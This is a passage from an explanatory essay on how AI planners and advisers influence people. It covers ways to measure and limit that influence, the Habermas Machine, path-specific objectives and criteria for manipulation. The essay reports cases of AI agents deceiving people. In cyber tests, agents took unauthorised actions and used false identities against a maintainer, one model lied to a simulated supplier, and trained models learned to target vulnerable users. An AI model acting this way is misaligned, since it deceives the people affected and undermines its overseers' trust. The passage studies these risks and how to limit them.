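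Of all these cases, this task gives the weakest reason to influence anyone. A fundraiser needs donors and a shop needs customers, but this challenge was fictional and its designers hadn't meant any outsider to take part. In 112 runs the agents took no unauthorised action of this kind, though this alone doesn't show they could solve the challenge by permitted means.

The most natural explanation is that the agent was taking a shortcut, because it chose the attack as a way to solve the challenge and adapted its methods to the person in its way. But a hacking test encourages a model to act like a hacker, and writing about hacking is full of false identities and pressure on insiders. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it may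 have been copying behaviour common in writing about hacking.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* notes that AISI deliberately made the tests permissive by allowing internet access and switching off some of the usual safety controls. The figure of 10 runs in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The tests do show that an agent can resort to deceiving a person even when its goal mentions no people.

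Researchers could learn more by repeating the challenge on a closed network with simulated maintainers. In some runs, the maintainer would appear to be a real person outside the test. In others, researchers would add an easier, permitted solution. If the agent left the maintainer alone when the maintainer seemed real, it had probably been treating the test as role-play. If it did so only when an easier solution was available, that would suggest it had targeted the maintainer as a shortcut.

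## How much influence a planner needs, and ways to limit it

Measles will not end unless more parents vaccinate their children, but an AI system planning to end measles doesn't necessarily have to persuade them. Nurses, family doctors and school rules already influence what parents do, and the system could rely on these influences. When a goal requires people to act differently, the AI has to change their behavior itself only if nobody else can or will.

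That was true of the AI Village's fundraisers, since nobody else was going to ask for donations on their behalf, but it isn't true of most plans in medicine and energy, where ministries, doctors and sellers already do most of the influencing.

A system that developers score on the number of measles cases still has an incentive to control vaccine uptake, no matter how many nurses are working on the same problem. Whether it approaches parents depends more on what its developers reward and allow than on what ending measles requires.

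### Three divisions of labour

An AI system and the institutions around it can share the work in three ways. Each leaves the system some influence.

| What the system does | Example | Who decides | Influence the system still has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies technology or forecasts | It designs a vaccine and forecasts coverage | A ministry | It affects which options the ministry has, and people react to published forecasts |
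| Advises or mediates | It recommends evening clinics, or drafts a compromise between parents and a school | Officials, or the people in the dispute | It chooses what to recommend, what to leave out and how to word it |
| Acts for itself | It books appointments, pays families and writes to parents | The system, within limits that officials set | It changes what people do directly |

A system that only supplies designs can still influence which one people choose. Suppose it could design a vaccine that needs one injection or a more effective one that needs three. If it shows the ministry only the first, the ministry can't consider whether the better protection justifies asking more of parents. Developers can reduce this influence by asking the system for several designs and the trade-offs between them. One of the pandemic systems described earlier did something similar, offering policies that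 ranged from strict to lenient.

If a system acts on its own, its limits have to work in advance, because an official who reads the log a day later can't unsend an email. One option is to require a person to approve each message, which turns the system back into an adviser. But if the system writes 5,000 messages a week and each takes two minutes to check, that is about 167 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Officials with that workload may start approving messages without reading them.

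### Advice that officials nearly always follow

How often officials follow a system's recommendations doesn't show how much influence it has. Suppose a ministry follows 95% of them. The system has almost no influence if officials would have made the same choices anyway, but it effectively makes the decisions if they approve whatever it recommends.

A better measure compares what officials do when the advice differs but the circumstances don't:

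influence = P(open a clinic | advice to open) − P(open a clinic | advice not to open).

If officials open 97% of the clinics that the system recommends and 12% of comparable ones that it advises against, its influence is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ministry can't get these numbers from ordinary records, because a good system recommends clinics that officials would want anyway. To measure the system's influence, the ministry could vary the advice at random in close cases, or have officials write down their own choice before they see the recommendation.

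Counting how often officials reject advice is also a poor way to check whether they review it carefully. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, and a tired official rejects 50 of the 1,000 at random. That looks like real oversight, but only about one of the rejected recommendations will be bad. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. A ministry could likewise test its officials by adding some recommendations it knows are bad.

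People may not notice an adviser's influence. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 participants, in which groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation between three charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake in total. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the facilitators steered the results. They said they preferred AI facilitation mainly because it was inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

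The 5.5-point figure is the largest shift in an exploratory analysis of several charities and facilitators, so the typical effect was probably smaller. The finding about trust is more worrying because it suggests a ministry can't rely on complaints to find out whether a system is steering people.

An AI may not even need an official role to influence a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents took part in groups without being mediators and, through many small adjustments, changed the conventions the groups settled on. From the outside, such a consensus can look like one that people reached by themselves. The experiment used one simple pattern of contacts, so the effect may differ in real communities, where some people have much more influence than others.

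### How fast institutions can move

If institutions take ten years to deliver a cure, people will be tempted to let the AI act on its own. There is disagreement about how much time institutions need.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI can partly work around delays caused by people. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists what would limit a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The limits include the speed of experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things and physical laws. They also include "constraints from humans", such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments.

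He expects these constraints to slow progress at first and matter less over time. AI might improve the trial system, help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy, or build laboratory models good enough to replace some human trials. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

His confidence falls as more people have to cooperate. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace. He argues that people usually adopt technology they can choose for themselves, while collective political decisions hold back technologies like nuclear power. The contrast between Pakistan's solar panels and its polio campaign fits this argument only partly, because many Pakistani parents refuse a vaccine they are free to accept.

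The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main opposing view in April 2025, in an essay called "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity and the internet. According to Aalborg University's summary for its students, they argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to use them. Narayanan illustrates this with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay and a book project. Language models are the invention, AI code editors are a product, and individuals building simple apps are early adopters. His example of the last stage, adaptation, is extremely personalised software. He stresses the large gap between models and products, and says testing a model doesn't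 show whether products built on it are useful.

The two sides partly disagree about which steps more intelligence can shorten. Suppose ending a disease takes 8 years of research, 4 years of trials and 8 years of delivery. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 years to 12.8. Even instant research would only reduce it to 12. If AI makes research ten times as fast and also halves the time for trials and delivery, the total falls to 6.8 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies something like the 12.8 years, while Amodei's depends on shortening trials and delivery too.

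Some critics think Amodei's estimate of progress is too high, and others think it is too low. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress because it considers human imperfections and legal constraints more binding than he does. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop improving once it is slightly smarter than the best humans. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

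In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which is about AI's dangers, Amodei repeats the definition of powerful AI he used when writing about its benefits, and says this is the level of AI that worries him. The definition covers a system that can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. The AI he expects to transform medicine would therefore act on its own in the laboratory, even if governments still controlled approval and delivery.

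Some ways around human constraints also let a few people make a decision that would otherwise need many people's consent. One of Amodei's examples is a *gene drive*, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, which could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It would take only one or a few central actions instead of a campaign to treat millions of people, but those people would live with the result whether or not they had agreed to it, and the mosquitoes would cross borders. Amodei says AI should look for such workarounds only within ethical limits, and he rejects coercing people who opt out of AI's benefits.

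The constraints Narayanan and Kapoor describe probably slow some uses of AI more than others. A new drug needs trials and a new power plant needs a permit, but a minister can start following a chatbot's advice immediately. AI's influence through advice could therefore spread well before the technologies it gives advice about.

### The Habermas Machine

When people disagree about what to do, an AI could try to help them agree without choosing for them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafts statements for this purpose. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

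1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in an election and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. The people rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of their favourite.
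6. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the people choose between the best old statement and the best new one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. It relies on predictions about particular individuals, although the system's only information about them is what they have just written.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The margin is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the originals about two times in three.

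Opinions also changed. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

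The system was trained to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their minds, but it changed them anyway, apparently because a good compromise is persuasive. Groups converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation itself rather than anything special about AI. If developers instead scored such a system on agreement after several rounds, it would have a control incentive over people's opinions, because changing them early would make later statements easier to write.

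### Does the drafter decide the outcome?

A mediator that writes the options can influence the result even if it counts every vote correctly. Suppose five parents have to agree on what a school should do during a measles outbreak, and there are three possible statements:

- A: keep unvaccinated pupils at home.
- B: offer vaccination at school first, and keep pupils at home only if the outbreak spreads.
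- C: give parents information and do nothing else.

Two parents rank them A, B, C. One ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If all three statements are available, B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. If the system never drafts B, A beats C by three to two. The parents would then endorse A, keeping pupils at home, although three of the five would have preferred B, a compromise they never saw.

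*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine, acknowledges this gap. The system avoided drafting identical statements, but had no specific mechanism to make them represent the range of views. The essay suggests letting people see and correct the system's predictions about them, and treats the system's statements as proposals that people can reject. In the school example, letting parents add their own statements would also help.

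Tessler and colleagues checked for some kinds of bias. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After deliberation, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant evidence that a slant in the AI's statements caused such shifts, but the estimated link was positive, so a small effect remains possible. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

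Other critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse the statement because they consider the process fair.

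The drafter's influence could grow with the size of the group. The essay on AI mediation suggests that 1,000 residents could split into 100 tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, then for clusters of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, but some views could also be lost at each stage. If a minority view has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 73% chance of reaching the final statement.

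*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take more time than most people will give. This would let many more people take part, but participants might no longer hear the arguments that could change their minds. They would depend on the AI to represent them accurately as well as to draft a fair compromise.

### Predicting people without a reward for changing them

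Developers can also limit influence by changing what they reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method for protecting *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. Something is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it.

Suppose *Z* stands for the delicate part, *a* is a plan and *ā* is a default plan, such as carrying on as before. An ordinary planner scores the plan by

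U(*a*, *Z*ₐ),

where *Z*ₐ is what people would believe if the plan went ahead. A *path-specific objective* scores it by

U(*a*, *Z*_ā),

where *Z*_ā is what they would believe under the default plan. In the causal diagrams described earlier, this removes every path that runs from the plan through people's beliefs to the goal. The system can still use what it knows about their beliefs, but gains nothing by changing them.

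Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path, because it has no rule against benefiting from the change.

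They also tested the method on a simulated article recommender. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so an ordinary system could get more clicks by making their tastes easier to predict. The path-specific objective slowed the change in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but it keeps them safe only if the system's unintended effects are also harmless.

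Limiting influence in this way can require better predictions. When a plan has several steps, developers can't learn from experiments alone what it would have scored if people's beliefs had followed the default path. They also need a simulation or further assumptions, and a good simulation has to model people. They could instead assume that beliefs will stay as they are today, which is simpler but could be badly wrong for a plan that lasts decades.

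### What the method costs in public health

Suppose vaccination coverage in a district is 85%, and developers treat parents' beliefs about vaccines as delicate. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | Gain from easier access | Gain from changed beliefs | Actual coverage | Coverage that the system counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Evening clinics | 4 | 0 | 89% | 89% |
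| Honest answers to parents' questions | 0 | 6 | 91% | 85% |
| False rumour of a shortage | 0 | 8 | 93% | 85% |

An ordinary planner would choose the rumour. One with a path-specific objective would choose evening clinics, since it gets no credit for changing beliefs. It would also reject the honest answers, because the method doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

The system also ignores any damage it does to people's beliefs. Suppose it could book an appointment for every child without asking the parents. Easier access would raise coverage by 5 percentage points, but parents' resentment would lower it by 4. Actual coverage would be 86%, but the system would calculate 90% and rank this plan above the clinics. Developers could penalise it for lowering trust, but that would again give it a reason to control trust.

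A designer could go further and treat uptake itself as delicate, so that the system has no reason to change whether parents vaccinate. Every plan in the table would then be scored as if uptake stayed at 85%, and the system would have no reason to choose any of them, because they reduce measles only by raising uptake. The system could still try to improve the vaccine, but even a perfect vaccine would not stop measles with 15% of people unvaccinated.

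The method works better if the system handles logistics and people do the persuading. The system could organise evening clinics, using forecasts of parents' trust to decide where to put them, while doctors and health officials, whom the public can question and replace, answered parents' questions. If the two effects are additive, coverage would reach 95%, the level needed to prevent outbreaks. Somebody still has to decide which beliefs are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical choice.

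### What counts as manipulation

Developers need a way to tell manipulation from other influence if they want to allow a planner to give honest answers but forbid it to spread false rumours. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence is harmful. They focus on systems that manipulate people without any human wanting them to.

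The criteria give different results for a school vaccination mandate and for three of the cases in the previous section.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert? | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School vaccination mandate | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| AI Village's false claims to charities | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably small |
| Opus 4.6's lie to a simulated supplier | Yes | Likely | Yes | None to real people |
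| Mythos 5's false identities | Yes | Likely | Yes | None known |

The mandate is coercive, but it isn't manipulative, because parents know what the government wants and how it is trying to get it. Mythos 5 did no known harm only because a maintainer recognised the malicious code, so a test that counted only actual harm would miss serious attempts.

Intent is the hardest criterion to apply to a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives one test, under which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. It is difficult to check what a language model predicts, because its written reasoning may be incomplete.

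*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for intention that doesn't depend on what a system writes. It proves that, under its own definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its goal. A path-specific objective therefore rules out intentionally changing beliefs in this sense, but it still allows side effects.

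Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Some tactics work even when people notice them. For example, most people recognise a "TODAY ONLY" deadline as a sales trick, but it still hurries some of them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert, so its description can include tactics that people notice.

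One could test for covert influence by telling some people how a message is meant to work, then comparing its effect on them with its effect on people who weren't told. Suppose honest answers raise vaccination bookings by 6 points among parents who weren't told, and by 5 among parents who know the system chose those answers to increase vaccination. A false rumour might raise bookings by 8 points, but have no effect on parents who know it is false. In that case, 1 of the 6 points from honest answers, and all 8 from the rumour, would depend on parents not knowing what the system is doing.

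Other tests examine the model's replies. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses 660 prompts to look for tactics such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. A test like this is easy to repeat on each new model, but it doesn't measure whether a reply would change what anyone does. It may also miss a model that manipulates only some people.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with the rest. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.
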